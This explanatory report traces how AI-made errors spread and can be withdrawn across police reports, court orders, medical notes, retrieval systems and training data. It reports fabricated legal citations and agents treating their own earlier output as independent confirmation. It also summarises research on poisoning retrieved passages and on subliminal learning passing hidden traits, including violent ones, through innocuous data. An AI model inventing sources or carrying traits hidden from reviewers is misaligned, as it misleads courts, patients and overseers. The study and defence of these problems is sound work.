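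If an agency keeps only the first AI draft but the officer works from a second, comparing the saved draft with the report would credit the officer with words that the software wrote. An early version of SB 524 required agencies to keep every draft, but legislators narrowed it. Guidance from the law firm LCW, *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, still tells agencies to keep all drafts. The bill's final text doesn't require this, but an agency that does it will have better records.

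The audit trail must identify the footage, but SB 524 does not require the agency to keep the footage for as long as the report. Other rules set how long footage is kept, so the trail could lead to a video that no longer exists. The law also covers only tools that write reports from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. It may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot, and it would not cover a search like the one that returned a nonexistent football match to West Midlands Police.

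The audit trail also does not cover what happens to a report after the officer signs it. A prosecutor may use the report to choose a charge, and a judge may use it to set bail. They would know from the notice on the report that AI was involved, but the police would have no list of people to warn if Axon later found a fault in the software.

At least one large agency has passed the new rules on to its staff. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists the notice, the signature and the duty to keep the first draft, and states that staff are responsible for the contents of their reports. Guidance like this doesn't show whether officers follow it. An auditor could test that by picking 100 reports with an AI notice and asking for the first draft of each. Finding AI-written reports without the notice would be harder, and would probably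 require the supplier's list of AI-drafted reports.

### How invented cases got into a judge's order

Courts keep a numbered list, called a docket, of every filing and order in a case. Dockets are largely public in the United States, so outsiders can see what a judge received and when. But the docket doesn't show how a lawyer or a judge's assistant wrote a document. This matters because AI tools sometimes invent court decisions to support an argument.

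A divorce case in Georgia shows how such inventions can spread. In October 2023 Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce. She argued that her husband, Sufyan Esaam, had not tried hard enough to find her before announcing the case through a published notice. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited decisions that don't exist. The judge then refused Shahid's request in an order that relied on two of those decisions.

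In the appeal court's ruling, *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) observes that Lynch appears to have drafted the order too. American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. This saves time, but a lawyer's mistake can become the court's if the judge signs the draft unchanged.

Shahid's side pointed out the error on appeal. In her reply, Lynch ignored the point and cited 15 cases, 11 of which were either invented or irrelevant. She used one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. On 30 June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order, told the lower court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could.

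The appeal judges could trace the two cases from the order back to Lynch's response because both documents were in the court's file. But their court corrects legal errors and does not hear new evidence, so they made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order. They wrote that they could "only speculate" that AI had prepared the appeal brief.

They did note that the share of bad citations, 73 per cent, was consistent with a general-purpose language model. In a study they cited, older models gave false answers to questions about a court's main ruling at least 75 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because giving a researcher a wrong answer is different from putting a bad citation in a brief, and the two percentages could be close by chance. The invented cases are much better evidence of AI use.

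Shahid also had no transcript of the hearing. Without one, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. She overcame that presumption because the error was visible in the order itself, which cited cases that did not exist. If the order had instead misreported what a witness said, she would probably have had no way to prove it.

The appeal ruling lists the bad citations in an appendix, so a real decision now contains the names of invented cases. Legal databases have to decide how to display these names, a problem discussed in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). If a database turned them into ordinary links or entries, someone who searched for them could think the cases were real.

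### Two orders from federal judges

Three weeks after the Georgia ruling, two federal judges had to replace or withdraw orders of their own. Their staff had used AI, and early drafts had gone onto the docket before the usual checks.

| | Judge Neals, New Jersey | Judge Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A securities claim involving the drug company CorMedix | A state law against diversity programmes in public schools |
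| Date of the order | 30 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Who used AI | A law school intern used ChatGPT for research | A law clerk used Perplexity to help with the draft |
| Errors | False quotations and wrong outcomes for real cases | Wrong parties, misquoted law and four people with no part in the case |
| Who noticed | The defendants' lawyers, who sent a letter on 22 July | The defendants' lawyers, who filed a motion |
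| What the judge did | Withdrew the order and later issued a final opinion | Replaced the order on 23 July |
| Where a copy survives | The clerk's office | The clerk's office and an exhibit to a later motion |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the errors in the rulings. The judges confirmed only in October that AI had been used, in letters answering questions from the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley. Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had broken his rule against using AI for legal research, a rule he had until then given staff only verbally.

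The dockets that summer showed that the orders were gone, but not why. In a note in his final opinion, Neals wrote that the court had issued a "preliminary draft opinion" by mistake, but did not mention AI. Wingate described his errors as "clerical" and later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in legal reasoning (Wingate, 2025).

Grassley wanted the original orders back on the public docket so that people could see what the courts had done. The judges feared that someone, particularly a person without a lawyer, might cite a faulty order as law. Both concerns are reasonable, and posting a copy marked "withdrawn" on every page would mostly address them. Wingate refused to put his order back, although anyone who knows where to look can find it attached to the later motion.

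His new office rules would also improve the records. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case to the final draft. If a cited case is invented, someone will notice that its printout is missing. Unlike a signature alone, the printouts are also evidence that somebody looked up the cases.

In all three cases, the losing side or its lawyers found the errors. They had a strong motive to check, the skill to do it, and public records of real decisions to check against. A defendant facing an AI-drafted police report has the same motive, but may not have the draft or any sign that one existed.

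### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth had 117 by then. Charlotin attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider invented material a major problem in the courts.

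He may be right about the trend, but recent counts are likely to grow. *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 cases on 17 May, and Charlotin added 879 over the next six months or so. If the quarterly figures go by decision date and the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of those 879 date from after 17 May. The other 180 or so would be older decisions that he found late.

The database can show how courts respond to invented material, what kinds of error they find and whether lawyers or people representing themselves were responsible. It mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, so it misses inventions that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed and ignored. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the database can't fairly be used to compare countries.

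It also can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. A fall in the count could mean that lawyers are making fewer mistakes, that judges have stopped writing about them, or that the mistakes have become harder to spot. A simple search exposes an invented case but not a false summary of a real one, like those in Neals's withdrawn opinion.

Totals also depend on what a researcher counts. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by including suspected as well as confirmed cases, while Charlotin leaves out most bare allegations.

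### From a doctor's visit to a medical record

Many doctors now use AI "scribes" to help write up patient visits. Speech recognition transcribes the conversation, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, and the doctor edits and signs it. This can give doctors more time to look at the patient instead of the screen, but other people may act on the note within hours.

*Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) explains why errors in AI-drafted medical notes differ so much in importance. A summary that wrongly says a patient has been vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably won't. A single error rate would count both mistakes equally, so it would be a poor guide to the harm AI notes do.

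The allergy could then spread in several ways.

- **Signature.** The doctor signs the note. The system records her name and the time, but not whether she read that line.
- **Copying.** At the next visit, another doctor copies the allergy into his own note, under his own name and date. After three visits, three notes agree, and they look like three separate confirmations.
- **Care.** A surgeon avoids penicillin and prescribes a less suitable antibiotic. The prescription doesn't mention the note.
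- **Billing.** Staff turn notes into codes that an insurer uses to decide payment. The allergy itself may not affect the bill, but a draft that wrongly says the doctor reviewed the patient's diabetes might support a charge for a more complex visit.

A hospital can trace the prescription and the bill only if software recorded the link, as was true of the stock forecast that used the wrong delivery rate.

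### How FHIR records provenance

Health systems increasingly exchange data through a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It comes from HL7, an organisation that sets technical standards for health records. FHIR divides a record into "resources", such as a test result, an allergy or a document.

One kind of resource, called Provenance, describes how other resources came to exist. It is adapted from W3C's PROV, so it has agents, activities and entities. HL7's *Resource Provenance* sets out the fields, which might look like this for the false allergy.

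| Field | Entry for the allergy |
|---|---|
| Target | The allergy record, version 1 |
| Activity and time | Creation, 14 May 2026, 10:40 |
| Agents | The AI scribe as author; the doctor as verifier |
| Entities | The transcript, as a source |
| Signature | The doctor's digital signature (optional) |

When the second doctor copies the allergy, his software could create another Provenance entry that lists the first note as an entity with the role "quotation". A hospital that discovered the mistake could search for every entry that lists the note, but it would miss text he copied by hand.

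A forward trace needs two HL7 resources, Provenance for the creation and updating of data and AuditEvent for its use. A hospital would search AuditEvents to find out who opened the allergy record, and Provenance to find anything that people or software made from it. Neither would show that the surgeon relied on the record unless the software also linked the prescription to the allergy.

Provenance is still a "trial use" part of FHIR's current release, so HL7 may change it in ways that break existing software. HL7 has published a ballot version of the next release, in which Provenance is marked "normative", or stable.

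### A label for AI-made data

HL7 is also writing a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, to marking data that AI has produced or changed. The November 2026 version requires a short label, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), on every resource that AI has influenced. It also describes an optional, fuller Provenance entry, which can name the AI system, its version, the prompt and any human reviewer.

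The guide is not yet an official standard. HL7 balloted a first version in January 2026, and the November text is a working build marked "not an authorized publication". The first official edition will be for trial use.

The label became compulsory only after the ballot. In August, according to Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), developers could still choose between the label and Provenance. John Moehrke, who works on the guide, had come to favour requiring the label. Without it, software has to search for Provenance every time it checks whether AI was involved, and finding none does not rule out AI involvement.

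That makes sense for a doctor who wants a quick warning on the screen. But the guide is also meant to help find affected data after someone discovers a fault in a model or prompt, and the optional Provenance record is more valuable for that because the label doesn't identify the model. Suppose a hospital has 200,000 labeled notes, and one faulty version of the scribe wrote 3,000 of them. Staff could find the 3,000 by searching the Provenance records, but with labels alone they would have to consider all 200,000.

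The label also doesn't show how much of a note AI wrote or whether a doctor checked it. Software can label a single item, such as one diagnosis, which is more informative. But the guide defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that might affect confidence in the data. If nearly every note gets a label, doctors will learn to ignore the labels.

HL7's guide relies on the system that produces or changes the data to record whether AI was involved, and it includes no way to detect a missing label. It also doesn't yet cover HL7's older formats, so a label might be lost when one hospital sends a note to another that still uses them.

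Malte Sussdorff, a developer, told Health Samurai's meeting that his software already used the guide's Provenance entries in two German practices with about ten doctors. The doctor approves each item the AI suggests, and the system saves it with its Provenance. He planned to add an "AI assisted" mark beside each one, which a doctor could click to see the details. Adding the guide to his product took about a day, so development time is probably not the main obstacle for new software, though a large hospital's older systems could be much harder to change.

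### Should the hospital keep the audio?

An AI scribe uses at least two models in a row, and either can make a mistake. The speech recogniser may transcribe "she's allergic" as "I'm allergic", or the language model may misinterpret a correct transcript. HL7's guide has no rules yet for such chains. Sussdorff's team handles them by saving the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance.

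What a hospital keeps determines which mistakes it can later identify.

| What the hospital keeps | The doctor's edits | The language model's errors | The speech recogniser's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed note only | No | No | No |
| Note and AI draft | Yes | No | No |
| Note, draft and transcript | Yes | Yes | No |
| Note, draft, transcript and audio | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There are good reasons to delete the audio anyway. A recording of a visit may include a patient crying, a remark about a spouse's drinking, or a child's voice in the background, none of which belongs in a medical record. Anyone who stole the recording would learn far more than they would from a summary. Patients may also speak less freely if they know the recording will be kept for years, and doctors may worry that lawyers will search it for a careless sentence.

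However, deletion also has a disadvantage for patients. Once the audio and transcript are gone, the signed note is the only account of the visit, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day won't remember which patient's sister had the allergy. The inspectors in the Birmingham case had the same problem because the notes of the Dutch call were lost. A hospital that deletes all its recordings and transcripts also can't measure how often its scribe is wrong.

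Keeping the transcript and deleting the audio is a reasonable compromise, but it protects privacy less than it seems to, because the transcript still contains the remark about the husband. It also makes a misheard word look like evidence, since a transcript containing "I'm allergic" would seem to confirm the false note.

A time limit on keeping the audio could work better if it depended on when the patient sees the note, and not only on a fixed number of days. In court the other side checks the citations, but in a hospital the patient is best placed to notice a false allergy, because she was in the room and knows which sister has it. If the hospital showed her the note within a few days and kept the audio until she had had a fair chance to read it, they could settle any disagreement by listening to the recording. A hospital that deletes the audio as soon as the doctor signs removes that evidence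 before the patient has seen the note.

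## What happens when other AI systems consume the output?

When AI systems reuse each other's outputs, one error can look like several independent confirmations. The same thing happens when several doctors copy a false allergy from one note into a patient's record, but AI systems can spread the error much faster because one system's output can become another's input within seconds. If two sources are each wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong only about one time in a hundred if they are independent, but one time in ten if the second copied the first.

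Supplier report A, with its false delivery rate of 97 per cent, could reach other AI systems by four routes.

| Route | What carries over | Record that normally exists | How the wrong rate could seem confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent in the same task | The text that the first agent passes on | The log of the software running the agents | A checking agent reads summary D and approves the figure |
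| An agent's stored memory | A short note, often without its source | The note, perhaps with a date | The agent recalls 97 per cent, then finds A, which agrees |
| Search and retrieval | Passages from a page or file | Citations in the answer | A search returns A, B and D, which all give 97 per cent |
| Training data | Small changes to a model's internal settings | At best, a list of datasets | A chatbot gives 97 per cent without looking anything up |

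### Another agent in the same task

An agent that takes over from another usually receives the earlier agent's text but not the pages that agent read. If the manufacturer adds a third agent to check summary D, and that agent can only compare D with report A, it will find that the figures match. An investigator could see that the third agent had only D and A if one database recorded all three agents, as in PROV-AGENT. If the agents belong to different companies, the last company may have only the text.

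*Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) proposes hiding the list of contributors in the text itself. This list, called a "chronicle", has one slot for each step, and all the slots start empty. If agent 1 writes first, agent 2 second and agent 1 third, the chronicle changes from 000 to 100, then 120, then 121.

Every possible chronicle has its own codeword, which marks half of the language model's vocabulary. At each step, the software does the following:

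1. It reads the chronicle hidden in the text that the agent received, and adds the agent's number in the next slot.
2. It looks up the codeword for the new chronicle and makes the model favour the marked word pieces. A setting called the bias strength, δ, multiplies their odds against unmarked ones by e^δ, which is about 2.7 when δ is 1, 7.4 when it is 2 and 20 when it is 3.
3. To read the result, it counts how many word pieces in the text fit each possible codeword, and picks the chronicle with the highest count.

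This method resembles an ordinary text watermark, except that it carries a sequence of names instead of a single yes or no. Chang and Echizen describe the records as "signed and time-stamped", but the signature is the agent's number and the time stamp is the agent's place in the sequence. No agent has a secret key of its own, so anyone with the list of codewords could presumably write text with a false history.

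In their test, two to four agents took turns continuing the last paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text and wrote up to 150 tokens. The chains had three to six steps, and the researchers ran each setting 100 times. With δ at 2 or 3, the software recovered the sequence almost perfectly. With δ at 1, it made more mistakes as the chains got longer, because an early mistake carries forward into every later chronicle.

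The hidden record also survived substantial editing. With two agents and δ at 3, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when the researchers replaced 60 per cent of the words with synonyms. With four agents, it fell below 90 per cent once they replaced 40 to 50 per cent of the words. They did not test paraphrasing or translation, which are closer to what happens when an agent summarises a report.

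The method is far from ready for office use. A stronger bias makes the text less fluent. All the agents in the test ran on the same small Llama model, and the method requires agents to share a vocabulary, which models from different companies generally don't. It also requires the length of the chain to be fixed in advance. The number of chronicles to check is (n + 1)^T for n agents and T steps, so it grows from 15,625 for four agents and six steps to about 670 billion billion for ten agents and 20 steps.

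The software also always picks the best-scoring chronicle, so without a minimum score it would list agents even for a text that a person wrote. Even a correct chronicle would show only that the purchasing agent and the second agent both worked on summary D, not which of them introduced the wrong figure.

### An agent's stored memory

Many agents save short notes for use in later jobs. After writing report A, the purchasing agent might save "Supplier delivers 97 per cent on time". Someone corrects the report in May, and in July another department asks the agent whether to renew the contract. The agent recalls its note, finds an old copy of the report in a shared folder, and answers that two sources agree, even though it wrote both.

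The note is harder to trace than the report because it is short, has probably been reworded, and may not name its source. Software that tidies an agent's memory can make tracing even harder. If it merges a note based on report A with one based on summary D, the merged note might say "97 per cent, confirmed by two documents".

A better note would include the report's identifier and version, the type of source, and whether anyone had checked the figure. These details belong in fixed fields, which worked far better than prose caveats in the LaunderBench test. The manufacturer's lineage graph should also record each note as derived from the report. Otherwise, a forward query from A won't find the note, and whoever corrects the report will have no reason to look in the agent's memory.

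### Search and retrieval

AI systems often search the web or a company's files before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software adds the passages it finds to the model's context, and the model writes an answer that usually cites them. These citations are the record most visible to readers on any of the four routes, but they identify only the immediate source, so a reader who sees board paper B cited can't tell from the citation that B took its figure from A.

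Citations can also be wrong. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 per cent of them. An investigator who followed those citations would not find the claims' real sources.

Repetition makes a model more likely to accept a falsehood. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered the passages that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved when checking facts. The model never accepted the falsehood when no passages were altered, but it did in 35.7 per cent of cases with one altered passage, 54.0 per cent with two and 72.0 per cent with three. Larger models may be harder to fool. But a search that returned report A, summary D and board paper B would have much the same effect as three altered passages, even though nobody meant to deceive.

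### When chatbots cite an AI-written encyclopedia

Grokipedia is the best-documented case of AI systems citing another system's work. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with about 885,000 articles written by its model, Grok. Within a few months, ChatGPT, Google's AI tools, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot had begun to cite it. The marketing software company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2 per cent, according to a report in The Verge quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or about 21 per cent.

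*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law) reports that Ahrefs later counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Grokipedia's share is small, but many of its citations appeared in answers to obscure questions, for which few other sources exist to contradict a mistake. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) also found that Grokipedia was good at finding little-known details, which may be why chatbots use it for such questions.

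An answer that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may be citing one text twice. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's articles under a Creative Commons licence were on average 90 per cent similar to the matching Wikipedia articles. If Grok copied a wrong date from Wikipedia, both would give the same wrong date, and Grokipedia could keep it after an editor corrected Wikipedia.

The Grokipedia articles that differ more from Wikipedia can pass on a slant as well as facts. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half of the Democrats, and the most liberal politicians came across as further left than on Wikipedia. A chatbot that summarises one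 of these biographies may repeat the slant without stating anything false.

*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found that Grokipedia's published log of suggested edits, which should help people trace a claim, was unreliable. A mass rewrite in March seems to have broken the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, so the log relabelled many accepted edits as rejected. Nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

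They also found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August, when 13,002 suggestions were waiting for review. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had resumed checking articles and processing suggestions. A chatbot that cited Grokipedia during the summer could therefore have repeated a mistake that a reader had reported months earlier.

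### How many sources are AI-written?

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the pages the chatbots cited through an AI-text detector. About 16 per cent of the 19,154 pages they could read appeared to be AI-written. The share was highest for Copilot, at 27.8 per cent, followed by Gemini (14.7), Perplexity (9.4) and ChatGPT (7.3).

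These figures are probably too low. When the researchers tested the detector on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31.4 per cent. If its miss rate was the same in the audit, and it wrongly flagged almost no human writing, the true overall share would be about 23 per cent.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) found a much higher share for ChatGPT, 42.7 per cent in June 2026, up from 38.9 per cent in January. The study used a different detector and counted pages of mixed authorship as AI-written. Most of its questions also asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers have a strong motive to publish articles that answer these. The share was 27.5 per cent on more general questions, so ChatGPT's reliance on AI-written sources seems to depend heavily on the topic.

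Search software may also favour AI-written pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a study by Kakimov and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for search rank.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as AI-written pages multiply. They started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and had a model combine those pages into new articles optimised for search. When AI-written articles made up 67 per cent of the collection, they filled about 80 per cent of the top ten results. With a standard keyword search, they also received 87 per cent of the citations.

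The answers were about as accurate as before, at roughly 68 to 70 per cent, because the new articles repeated facts from the original pages. A company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the change. But the change is a serious problem for tracing, because most citations now led to a rewritten article instead of the original page.

### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith also studied what happens when a model finds articles based on its own earlier answers. They asked a model the same question ten times, with real web pages as sources. They then had it turn one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the sources with that article, and repeated the process.

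One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, GPT-5.2 gave ten different lists. After five rounds, all ten answers named the same streamers. One streamer who had appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was gone. This agreement came largely from the model's own articles.

Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6 per cent ended in this kind of collapse. In a more realistic version, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search, and answers to about three-quarters of the questions still collapsed. Without the new articles, answers did not collapse.

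The models cited articles based on their own answers far more often than other sources.

| Type of source | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Web page by a person | 7.4% |
| Web page by AI | 9.4% |
| Article based on the model's own answer | 38.9% |

Quality explains only part of the gap. Among sources that an AI judge gave top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the models cited 38.2 per cent of their own articles and 13.3 per cent of the others. If the manufacturer's agents all use one model, they may similarly give report A more weight than the supplier's delivery records.

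The simulations don't show that this is already happening on the web, because they add no new human writing, while people keep publishing online and commercial systems may filter out near-duplicates. Filtering out AI-written pages would not fully solve the problem, because a journalist who asks a chatbot for the best films and then writes the article herself still passes on the chatbot's list.

### Training on model output

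Training leaves the weakest trail of the four routes. A developer may keep a list of the datasets it used, but training turns them into billions of numerical settings. Druck and Smith note that a model answering from these settings alone cannot attribute its answer to a particular document. A large model is unlikely to learn the supplier's delivery rate from a single report. But if the figure had spread to hundreds of web pages, a chatbot might repeat it from memory, and a buyer might take its answer as an independent check.

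Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when developers repeatedly train models on model output, the text the models produce becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the original human writing. They called this model collapse.

Druck and Smith use a die to explain how information is lost when models train on other models' output. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose odds match the results. There is a 73 per cent chance that at least one number doesn't come up in those ten rolls, and the new die can never roll that number. Each later die made this way can lose more numbers but never regain one. Similarly, a model's output is a limited sample of what it learned, so rare facts and unusual phrasing tend to disappear first.

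Keeping the original data prevents this. If each new die were based half on the latest rolls and half on the original fair die, every number would always have at least a one in 12 chance. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports a similar effect in real models, which collapsed when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original human data. In a simplified mathematical version of the second case, the errors stayed below a fixed limit however many generations followed.

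This remedy requires developers to know which text people wrote. They can be fairly confident about text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. For newer text, they depend on marks that may be absent and detectors that miss many AI-written pages.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in April 2026. The experiment has three steps:

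1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and have it generate something unrelated, such as lists of numbers.
2. They filter out anything that refers to the trait.
3. They train a "student" model on what is left and ask it about its favourite animal.

Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that student models named owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent without this training. The effect also occurred with computer code and simple mathematics. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that student models could even pick up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

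The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same or very similar base models. Nature Asia gives an example in which both are GPT-4.1, and notes that the mechanism is unclear and that most of the traits were simple. One likely explanation is that two copies of a model store a trait in the same internal settings, so training one to imitate the other's numbers also shifts that trait's settings. Training a different model on the same numbers would shift different settings.

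Researchers disagree about how widely the effect applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small set of added values instead of the whole model. Researchers have found the effect in two openly available models and in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish details of its fine-tuning, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the results from OpenAI's models.

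If the effect does occur in ordinary training, a developer can't rule out a harmful trait by reading the data. Searching the number lists for "owl", for example, would find nothing. A developer who kept a record of which model generated the data, and of any faults later found in that model, would at least know which student models to test.

### Can a producer tell that a model trained on its output?

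*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander and colleagues, showed that a language model trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the words the watermark favours. Someone with the watermark's key can check for this preference by having the model write a large amount of text and counting those words. The researchers found that training on unmarked text was hard to detect in the most realistic conditions.

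Even a tiny preference can be detected in enough text. Suppose a watermark favours half the vocabulary, and training on watermarked text raises a model's use of that half from 50 to 51 per cent. The increase would be indistinguishable from chance in a passage of 200 word pieces, but in about 45,000, an increase that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports results at least that strong when only 5 per cent of the text used for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, was watermarked.

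Five per cent is still a large share to come from one producer. A competitor copying an agent's answers in bulk could easily reach it in a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples, where it would be 1,000 examples. In a dataset drawn from the whole web, report A would be a tiny fraction.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark themselves but lose the ability after further training on ordinary text. The absence of a watermark in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that its developer did not use watermarked text. Finding the watermark doesn't prove that the developer trained directly on the original model's output, because the developer might have trained on the output of another model that had already learned the watermark.

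*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a mark designed to last longer and be harder to filter out. Passages about an invented entity are added to the training data, and a producer can later test for the mark by asking the model about that entity. Models memorized the entity better when the passages were longer, more numerous and more varied. This could suit a publisher with a large archive, but not the manufacturer, because an invented supplier in a purchasing report could mislead its own staff.

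| Test | Access the producer needs | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark trace | The key, and enough queries to collect a lot of text | The model learned from text with that watermark, directly or indirectly |
| Invented facts | Permission to ask the model questions | The model learned from the marked passages or copies of them |
| Search of the training data | The developer's files, or its cooperation | The developer had the text in its dataset |

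The manufacturer would usually not have the key, because the company that supplies its AI model controls the watermark. If report A came from Claude, Anthropic could in principle test another company's model, but a positive result would suggest only that the developer had trained it on some text from Claude. To find out whether that text included report A, the manufacturer would need someone to search the training data for it. Even a match would not show that the report had changed any of the model's answers.

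## Can a faulty output be withdrawn after it has spread?

Suppose the manufacturer discovers the wrong delivery rate in supplier report A after its board, a contractor and several AI systems have received the report. It can correct the original in a minute, but the copies will still contain the old figure, and so will everything people and software have based on it. A proper withdrawal takes five steps, and each needs a different record.

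| Step | What the manufacturer does about report A | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the faulty artefacts | Finds every version of A with the wrong rate, and any other report based on the same misread page | Version history and the agent's log |
| Find their descendants | Runs a forward query from A, which should return B to G | Lineage graph |
| Reach the holders | Writes to everyone who received A or a descendant | Handover records with working contact details |
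| Correct or replace the copies | Issues a new version, reruns forecast E and changes the agent's stored note | File locations, hashes and links to stored notes |
| Review decisions | Asks whether the contract would have gone ahead at 79 per cent | Reasons that people wrote down at the time |

A gap at one step affects all the later ones. If the forward query misses email F, nobody will ask whether the contract depended on it. A holder missing from the records gets no notice. For example, the customer who received two pasted paragraphs will hear about the mistake only if the contractor's planner remembers the chat and passes the warning on.

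Deleting A is the easiest response but achieves the least. Contract G stays in force, and the supplier, which may never have claimed a rate of 97 per cent, has no obvious reason to release the manufacturer from it. The manufacturer can still prepare for late deliveries by holding more stock or finding a second supplier.

Deleting the report also destroys evidence, because someone who later finds "97 per cent" in an old email could no longer look up the report and learn that the figure was wrong. As with the withdrawn court orders, it would be better to keep a clearly marked copy with a link to the corrected version.

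### When a whole model version is at fault

If an agent misreads a page, the error affects one report and any later work that draws on it. A fault in a model, or in the servers that run it, can affect any output from a certain period, and those outputs may have nothing else in common. To find them, a company needs an index of its outputs by model version and time.

Anthropic had three faults of this kind in August and September 2025, which it describes in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

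| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
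| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | Haiku 3.5, 25 August to 4 September; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time |

Users learned about this in stages. On 9 September, Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted a status notice that listed the affected models and dates and gave the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected as "a small percentage". Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list, and on 17 September it linked to the full account. In that account, Anthropic explains the causes in detail and asks users to keep reporting problems, but gives them no way to find out which of their earlier answers were affected.

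Suppose a company had used Sonnet 4 to write 1,000 short reports between 5 and 28 August, using one request for each. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, about eight would be affected, and the company would have to recheck all 1,000 to find them. The actual number could be far from eight, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Outputs corrupted with stray Thai characters would be easier to find, because the company could search its files for those characters.

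Anthropic was probably in a better position to find the misrouted requests. It reported that about 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. That figure presumably comes from routing records, which Anthropic might have used to list the affected requests for each customer. The other faults were harder to find, partly because Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' conversations. This protects privacy, but it also kept engineers from examining the bad answers.

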